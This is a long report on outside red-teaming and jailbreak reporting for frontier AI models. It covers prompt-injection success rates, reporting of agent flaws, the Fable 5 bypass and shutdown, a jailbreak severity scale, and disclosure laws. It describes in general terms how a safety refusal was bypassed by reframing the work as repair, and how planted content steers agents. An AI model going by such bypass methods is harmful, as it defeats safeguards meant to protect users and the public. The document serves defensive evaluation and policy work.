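If each attempt on Opus 4.6's computer-use agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 40 attempts. In fact, more than a fifth of the attacks had still failed after 200. Readers can see this pattern only if developers publish results for several numbers of attempts. VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published either results for 1 to 200 attempts or a comparison with safeguards on and off.

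OpenAI specifies that Astra had its safeguards enabled, but not whether Sol did, so part of the difference between their results could come from the safeguards rather than the model. The attacks came from earlier contest rounds, so presumably nobody had adapted them to Astra, and an attacker who can study Astra may do better.

OpenAI's own tests show a much bigger improvement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. For Astra, the indirect figure fell to 0.21%. That is an eighteenfold improvement, while Gray Swan's results imply a roughly 3.5-fold improvement per attempt. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models against injections and to test them, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting GPT-Red's style of attack. Gray Swan's figure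 is therefore the better guide to how Astra would handle unfamiliar attackers.

OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score close to the maximum. Those scores don't show that connectors are now safe. Gray Swan's attackers still broke some of Astra's scenarios, and tests of this kind measure how the model reacts to planted text, so they would not have found the flaws that CAISI exploited.

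### Results for Claude agents

Anthropic's models have lower published attack success rates on a similar Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 may be three times as resistant as Astra, but the benchmark draws on a series of contest rounds, and the published figures do not show that the two companies used the same attacks with equivalent safeguards. Comparisons within one developer's results are therefore safer.

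None of those figures is for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards target harmful requests from users, so they may do little to protect an honest user whose agent reads a planted instruction. Before Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the outside injection benchmark, which is encouraging for its successor.

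A company that wants to connect Fable 5.2 to its email shouldn't assume that Fable 5's 2.8% figure still applies or has fallen. It should start with the section on prompt injection in agents in the 5.2 system card and look for results on the kind of agent it plans to use. A model's ranking can differ between tests. Mythos 5 had the best Gray Swan result on record at the time, but Anthropic reported that it scored between two older models on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use safety tests.

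Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, up to 2.3% of real scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. But attackers look for situations nobody tested rather than choosing at random. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports OpenAI's view that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, will probably never be fully solved, and that still seems right. Developers should plan for some injections to succeed and limit what the agent can do when one does.

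### Reporting an interface flaw

A prompt and a reply may be enough to show a jailbreak, but a report on an agent needs a full trace, including the user's request, the planted content and its location, every tool call with its result, and the final message to the user. It should also list the model and product versions, the connectors in use and their permissions.

The number of runs matters as much as the trace. If an attack works once in 170 tries, a developer who repeats it ten times has about a 94% chance of never seeing it work and may close the report as mistaken. The developer needs about 500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. CAISI's attack, which worked half the time, had a 97% chance of working at least once in five runs.

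The report should also separate software flaws from model failures, since different people fix them. To tell them apart, testers can replace the model with a simple script that makes the same tool calls. If the script can open a file that the user has no right to see, the permission check is broken, whatever the model does. If the user was allowed to make every call, and the only problem is that a stranger's email prompted the model to make them, the model failed, and the product may also have given it too much freedom.

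Some attacks combine a software flaw with a weakness in the model. Testers should then report each part to the team that can fix it, and the whole chain to someone who can judge the overall harm. CAISI at first thought the two software flaws it found were useless to an attacker, and they would have looked that way if rated separately.

A connector joins two companies' software, so testers may find a flaw that belongs to a mail provider or plugin maker that never agreed to take part in the test. Other AI developers may use the same plugin and have the same problem, but the testers' confidentiality agreement with the AI developer may prevent them from warning any of these companies. The contract should therefore state who will notify the tool's maker, and how soon. In ordinary software security, the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline, often 90 days. The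 same approach would work here, provided the AI developer can't block the warning just because it would reveal an unreleased product. Testers also need either the tool maker's permission to attack its live service or their own copy of the service to attack.

Bug bounties developed around software bugs, which a researcher can usually reproduce on demand and an engineer can remove with a patch. They therefore suit a flaw that exposes somebody's login better than a planted email that works once in 170 tries, which a programme may exclude or accept only above a minimum success rate. Before starting, a researcher should check whether the programme accepts indirect injection, whether other companies' connectors are in scope, and whether an attack between two of the researcher's own accounts is sufficient proof.

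Repair times depend mostly on what has to change. OpenAI took one business day to fix the software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its work with UK AISI on biological safeguards, which also covered whole products, took much longer. From May to August 2025, the two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Several described configuration flaws that let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which OpenAI fixed by changing the product's settings. Other reports led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.

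A weakness in the model itself can take even longer to fix, because retraining may change other behaviour and the developer has to test the result. In the meantime, the developer can block the action that makes the attack worthwhile, for example by stopping the assistant from sending files to any address the user hasn't written to before.

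## From a finding to a fix and a release decision

After a tester reports a failure, the developer has to confirm it, judge how serious it is, fix it and check that the fix works. The people who decide on the release then need to know which failures remain.

### What happens to a finding

A good report lets someone who has never met the tester repeat the attack.

| Field | Why the developer needs it |
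|---|---|
| Full conversation or trace, with the time | To replay the attack and find it in the logs |
| Product, checkpoint and settings | To repeat the attack on the same version |
| Which model wrote the answer | Some products pass risky requests to a different model |
| Number of successes and failures | To estimate how often the attack works |
| The rule the answer breaks, if any | To tell a weak safeguard from a gap in the policy |
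| Results without the attack, and from other models | To see what the attack adds |
| Severity, with the tester's reasons | To decide what to fix first |
| Who else knows the technique | To judge how quickly others could use it |

Someone other than the finder then reproduces the attack, first on the version the tester used and then on the newest one. One alarming output proves little, because it doesn't show how often the attack works or what an attacker gains from it. Suppose a jailbreak leads a model to write a working exploit, and the developer repeats it 100 times and gets 30 exploits. What that means depends on the comparisons:

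- If the plain request also works about 30 times in 100, the jailbreak adds nothing. The developer should look at the model's refusals or its policy instead.
- If the plain request never works but a weaker public model can do the task just as often, a safeguard failed but an attacker gained little.
- If the plain request never works and no public model can do the task, the jailbreak gives attackers something new and the developer should treat it as urgent.

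Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, a cybersecurity news site, reports that a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Because Anthropic was judging its own product, an outsider's attempt to reproduce the examples would have been more convincing.

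Once the finding is confirmed, the developer rates its severity, for instance with OpenAI's two-part test, and assigns it to a named person who can change the layer that failed. Some findings don't fit any rule exactly. Ahmad and colleagues explain that when GPT-4o imitated users' voices, the problem was partly a fraud risk and partly a product fault, because the model should have kept to its preset voices. OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and a test that detects departures from those voices. The recordings covered many accents, so they also helped OpenAI check how well the model performed and refused requests for different speakers.

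After the fix, the tester who found the problem should attack the model again. The developer then adds the attack, several variations and some similar harmless requests to its regression set, the tests it reruns on every new version.

### Who decides on a release

The developer's leaders normally decide whether to release a model. Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside testers have no vote, and their results usually reach the decision-makers through the developer's own staff, who can easily leave a caveat out of a summary. A simple precaution is to give the decision-makers the testers' own unedited summary, a list of unresolved findings, and the model version each tester had. Ahmad and colleagues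 acknowledge that testers and developers may disagree about what is acceptable, so the list should include findings the developer rejected, and why.

The leaders' main options are to release the model, release it with restrictions, delay it until a fix is ready, or withhold it. Releasing it without restrictions makes sense if the remaining problems are minor or other safeguards contain them. Restrictions work when the danger comes from abilities the developer can separate from the rest. A delay is useful only if someone has a plausible fix and time to retest it.

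Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its cybersecurity abilities. It gave the model only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, through Project Glasswing, and hoped to release models with similar abilities more widely once it had strong enough safeguards. Two months later, it judged that its safeguards were strong enough.

A capability test also changed the terms of that wider release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's shell, a step in designing viruses that carry gene therapies. The test used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous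 virus. Partly for this reason, Anthropic stopped relying on filters for a narrow set of bioweapons questions and sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This change allowed an earlier release for other users, although biologists lost a good deal of legitimate help.

### What Anthropic claimed when it launched Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to Glasswing partners. Fable's classifiers sent cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. On average, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

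The launch post contains three separate claims about outside testing of the cyber safeguards:

- An external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing."
- Outside red-teaming organisations had not yet found a universal jailbreak for long agentic tasks, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial testing window.
- One outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

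Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a person use the model "as if its safeguards were not present". The 1,000-hour claim therefore covered only the most serious kind of jailbreak, and only what the bounty's participants had found by launch. Even on generous assumptions, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would be consistent with a rate of one every 333 hours on average. Anthropic did not claim that nobody could get a prohibited answer. It wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and in the system card it called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

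The most worrying outside result came from UK AISI. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Fable 5's system card reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to multi-turn agentic work within days. Anthropic treated this as progress towards a universal jailbreak rather than a complete one. Even so, a reader who remembered only the 1,000 hours would overestimate the safeguards.

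### The bypass and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), it is unclear whether Amazon tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request.

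Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls that barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a congressional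 committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required.

People with the power to stop the model had therefore heard about the finding before anyone had settled how serious it was. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times, and a source close to the company said officials had not objected. But there was no agreed process for handling a serious report that arrived after launch.

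### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, received the Amazon paper from Anthropic and appears to be the only outside expert who read it. She explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then presented the job as an ordinary repair and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris considers this normal defensive work and argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

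Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the controls, described the flaws as few, minor and previously known. It said other public models could find them without any bypass. By then Anthropic was also citing "thousands of hours" of red-teaming, a total that covered the bounty and work by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff.

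Anthropic added on 30 June that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic called the technique a borderline case that exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Still, Fable's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, so a safeguard seems to have failed, even if the attacker gained nothing.

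The administration considered the bypass much more serious. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's cyber abilities. He also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that it is hard not to call a bypass serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

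Anthropic's comparisons covered only what the technique had unlocked so far, but the officials were worried about what else it might unlock. If a weaker model can produce the same outputs, those outputs are not very dangerous. The technique might still work on a harder target, where Fable could do something the weaker models can't.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes an experiment that could settle this. It would use real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is would try to exploit the code using Fable and the reported technique, while others would try with the weaker models. If the attempt with Fable did no better, the bypass would be minor.

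Neither side published a result like this. The available evidence favours Anthropic's view, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which ran the comparisons and chose to share the paper with Moussouris. The officials published no technical support for their claim about full cyber abilities.

Anthropic and Moussouris described the bypass as narrow, so on their accounts it did not contradict the launch statement, which concerned universal jailbreaks. If the officials were right, the bypass might have met Anthropic's definition of universal. The statement about the bounty would then still have been true on 9 June, but a very poor guide to what people could do two days later.

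A short pause for Fable 5 while the two sides ran Mowshowitz's test would have been reasonable. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down, but for political reasons, since he believes no jailbreak took place. The case for blocking Mythos 5 was much weaker. Its users already had permission to do this kind of work and didn't need a bypass, so blocking it mainly took a tool away from defenders.

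### The repair and the return

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a letter described by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them.

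Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. Researchers at the US centre CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but in its post Anthropic attributes only the general judgement of strength to CAISI. Anthropic also doesn't mention a retest by the Amazon researchers, who were the obvious people to look for a way around the fix.

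The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found coding more restricted and got no answers to basic biology questions. These were significant drawbacks, given that the bypass may not have helped attackers at all.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff will work alongside government evaluators, and it will share new safeguards for officials to test independently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July. Government testers may now have more influence over a launch than when Anthropic released Fable 5, although the company still makes the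 first decision.

### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

At the start of July, Anthropic published a first draft of the severity measure it is developing with other companies, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS. Companies and governments could both use it to describe a finding like Amazon's. Raters score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If the answer is no further, the rating stops at CJS-0.
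- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero here.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

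The total determines the level, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. In the table, the examples for CJS-0 and CJS-4 are Anthropic's, as reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The others illustrate how the criteria might combine.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Informational | The model gives a harmless example of a database attack, taken from common tutorials |
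| CJS-1 | Low | A technique gives novices slight help with one kind of flaw, after many skilled attempts |
| CJS-2 | Medium | A technique saves attackers real work on a few related tasks but needs manual effort |
| CJS-3 | High | A technique speeds up experts in several kinds of attack but isn't yet public |
| CJS-4 | Critical | A publicly shared prompt switches off safe behaviour across many offensive tasks |

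Raters can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example because a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, no quick fix exists, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

A rating also depends on when the rater makes it. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging tool that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could, it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same output would rate CJS-0. Developers should record the date of each rating and which other models they compared.

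The Amazon bypass would probably rate CJS-0 by Anthropic's account, since weaker models could do everything it unlocked. It would rate several levels higher by the officials' account. With a shared scale, both sides would have seen that they disagreed about capability gain, but not who was right.

Capability gain is also the easiest score to get wrong. A cautious researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak on simple or already public flaws, as the Amazon team did. A rater who looks only at those outputs will give a score of zero, even if the technique would also work on something dangerous. Before scoring it zero, the rater should try the technique on tasks that only the newest model can do.

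CNAS had proposed a different scale on 26 June. Its four criteria are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how widely available it is, and depth, meaning whether it works for one message, a conversation or a long agentic task. Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that fails halfway through a long task may not help an attacker much. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce the attacks, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. The government's response could then range from asking for a patch to restricting access to verified users or ending public access.

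An outside assessor would address one of Resilient Cyber's criticisms, that companies shouldn't own the scale that rates their own products. Resilient Cyber would prefer that it belong to a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that sets software security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project, but companies that own the scale do have the conflict of interest he describes.

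He also criticizes the scale for ignoring where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. He points to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, on which US federal agencies long based their repair deadlines. The government has since switched the agencies to a method that takes more account of circumstances. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so customers will have to do some of the assessment themselves, and many probably won't.

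Companies that work on a draft do not necessarily adopt it. OpenAI used its own two-part test for GPT-6 Astra in September. In its later card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That wording matches the top level of the scale, but readers can't tell from it whether there were findings at lower levels. A count of findings at each level would be more informative.

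### Bounties and repairs after launch

Along with the scale, Anthropic announced a reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. Tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt don't count, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The company is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

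A programme that stays open after launch reaches people the developer would not have thought to hire, and they attack the product customers use. But if the bounty pays only for universal jailbreaks, a researcher with a narrow one has little reason to submit it and may post it online instead. A developer could pay smaller amounts for narrow jailbreaks that give attackers a real gain, so that it hears about them before they become public.

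Old bounty reports are also useful as a regression set. 0DIN (2026), a company that runs bounties for AI flaws, tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though 11 is a minimum because the shutdown cut the Fable test short. 0DIN sells a scanner for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding problems, but the result fits Anthropic's position that Fable was harder to jailbreak than its predecessors but not immune. It also shows that a model with "no universal jailbreaks" can still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks.

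Fixing reported techniques one at a time has limits. Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, not to others an attacker might switch to. Even the original technique might work if repeated. If the classifier missed 1% of attempts and each attempt were independent, 100 tries would give an attacker about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. What got through might be useless, and monitoring might catch the attacker first, but the classifier alone would not be enough.

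There are also theoretical reasons to expect more jailbreaks. In June 2026, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find. Attackers also improve. CNAS reports that in January 2026 results, Anthropic's defences withstood over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI introduced a stronger automated attack that needs only a model's responses.

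After a report, the developer should look for the reason the attack worked. If a classifier reacts to how a request sounds and not to what the answer would let someone do, blocking one phrasing will leave many others that still work. Fixing the cause takes longer, so the developer may need a narrow block in the meantime. It should remove that block once the better fix works, or the block will keep causing harmless requests to fail.

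The developer also has to find out whether anyone used the technique before the fix. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests. Customers give up some privacy for this. If a researcher waits two months to report a jailbreak, the records of its earliest use will already be gone.

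## What the rules require and what developers disclose

None of the US laws on frontier AI in force in December 2026 requires a developer to let outsiders red-team a model before release. EU law requires adversarial testing of the most capable models but doesn't specify who must do it. The EU's detailed rules on outside evaluators are in a code that developers can decline to sign. Most outside testing therefore still depends on each developer's choice.

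| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks about outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Adversarial testing, by staff or outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Independent evaluators, with two exemptions |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Binds federal agencies, voluntary for developers | Government access for up to 30 days |
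| California's SB 53 | Law, in force | Disclosure of how far third parties took part |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure on California's model |
| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | The same, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| A developer's safety policy | Company promise, which SB 53 makes binding on large developers | Whatever the developer writes |

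### The EU code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can comply by following the Code of Practice or, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), by using other methods. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, and xAI has signed its safety chapter, according to the Commission page quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign, but it still has to obey the Act.

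The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, covers four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for these risks. The tests must check whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks, so the duty covers red-teaming as well as capability evaluations. An independent evaluator may not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how much income from one developer counts as dependence, which matters a good deal for private firms.

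A developer may go without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that met the Code's conditions. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on tests of general and dangerous abilities, and have no known changes that would materially raise the risk. This exception suits minor updates, but a new flagship model will rarely qualify because it usually scores higher.

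The other exemption applies when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is easier to abuse, since good testers may turn down an offer because the terms are bad, though the developer must justify the omission to the EU's AI Office.

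The Code says evaluators should get enough access, information, computing power and time. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal activity and a helpful-only version. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without the evaluators' permission. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example of enough time, so a developer can argue that a particular test needed less. Most published testing windows are shorter than that, so many developers will probably have to make that argument or start testing earlier.

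The AI Office receives an unredacted report by the time the model goes on sale, including any available reports from outside evaluators that confidentiality terms allow. The release doesn't need the office's approval. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report, which can leave out the outside evaluators' reports. Officials might first read a tester's warning three weeks after customers get the model. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

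### The US framework for cyber tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence.

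*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release. But the order counts them from the release to trusted partners, so officials may have the model for longer before the public gets it. The 30 days are a maximum, whereas the EU's 20 business days (about four weeks) are a minimum for most tests.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. The order describes a capability evaluation, so a developer's statement that it took part doesn't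 mean that anyone attacked the model's safeguards.

Government testers have also become less free to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI, the US testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. Three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to do the same. More developers can therefore say they gave their model to the government, but that statement tells the public less while CAISI's reports are paused.

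Developers also have reasons to cooperate that aren't in the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to stop access to Fable 5.

In October, three federal agencies published guidance, also voluntary, on securing the environments in which developers test agents. The agencies want developers to work more with independent auditors and to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

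### State laws

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." They can do this in a system card, and a developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

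The law should still make published accounts more reliable. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers must also describe and justify any redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Large developers also have to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promises outside tests of every major model, California can enforce that promise, which gives the company a reason to keep it vague.

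The required summaries cover only catastrophic risk, which means certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Outside tests for bias or self-harm don't have to appear in them.

New York's RAISE Act now largely follows California's template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized". Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state to require this. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

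A late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes how the audits would work. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying and require that review take place at its offices. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the enacted law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report.

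These auditors check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, but they don't have to attack the model. They might catch a system card that exaggerates the outside testing. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every audit even if no outsider had tried to break its safeguards.

### Nine questions for a published account

Since the laws require so little detail, readers have to judge for themselves how much a developer's account of outside testing is worth. These questions cover the main points:

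1. Who tested? Look for names, who paid the testers, and whether they could publish without the developer's approval.
2. Which version did they have, and did anyone repeat the important tests on the release version?
3. What access did they get, and which safeguards were switched on?
4. How long did they have? A useful answer gives working days and tester-hours, or attempts for automated attacks.
5. Which topics did they cover, and how was the time divided between them?
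6. What did they find? Look for the number of findings at each level of severity, and for what counted as a finding.
7. What did the developer fix, and what did it leave unfixed?
8. Who confirmed the fix? The best answer is the tester who found the problem.
9. What did the developer withhold, and why?

The table applies the questions to five accounts. The Anthropic column covers the claims the company made at Fable 5's launch about outside cyber testing, because later events tested those claims. Anthropic has since released newer models. The last three columns cover models from 2025, so they don't show how Google, Meta and DeepSeek report now.

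| | GPT-6 Astra card (September 2026) | Claude Fable 5 launch claims (June 2026) | Gemini 2.5 Pro technical report (2025) | Llama 4 card (April 2025) | DeepSeek R1 paper (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | UK AISI, Apollo, Gray Swan, SecureBio, four private firms | UK AISI, bounty participants, unnamed partners | Unnamed outside groups | Unnamed experts, possibly staff | Not stated |
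| Version | Near-final for Apollo | Not stated | An early preview, not the final model | Not stated | Not stated |
| Access | Grey-box for the four firms | Not stated | Black-box | Not stated | Not stated |
| Time | Three days for Apollo, not stated for the firms | Over 1,000 hours for the bounty, a "brief" window for UK AISI | A number of weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Topics | Misuse, misaligned action, prompt injection | Cyber misuse | Autonomy, societal harm, cyber, weapons | Weapons, child safety, cyber | Not stated |
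| Findings | Attacks on outside targets in simulation, no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | No universal jailbreak, but progress towards one | No individual tester reports | No catastrophic cyber risk | Not stated |
| Fixes | Mitigations for jailbreaks OpenAI found itself | Not stated | No list of fixes | No list of fixes | Not stated |
| Who confirmed them | OpenAI, with tests still under way | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
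| Withheld | Biological threat scenarios | Not stated | Testers' names and full reports | Not stated | Not stated |

A developer marked "Not stated" may still have done the work. DeepSeek, for example, may have let outsiders test R1 without mentioning it, but readers can't give it credit for testing it didn't disclose. Llama 4 and R1 came out before SB 53. A large developer covered by that law must now disclose whether third parties took part, but it can still omit the information in most of the other rows.

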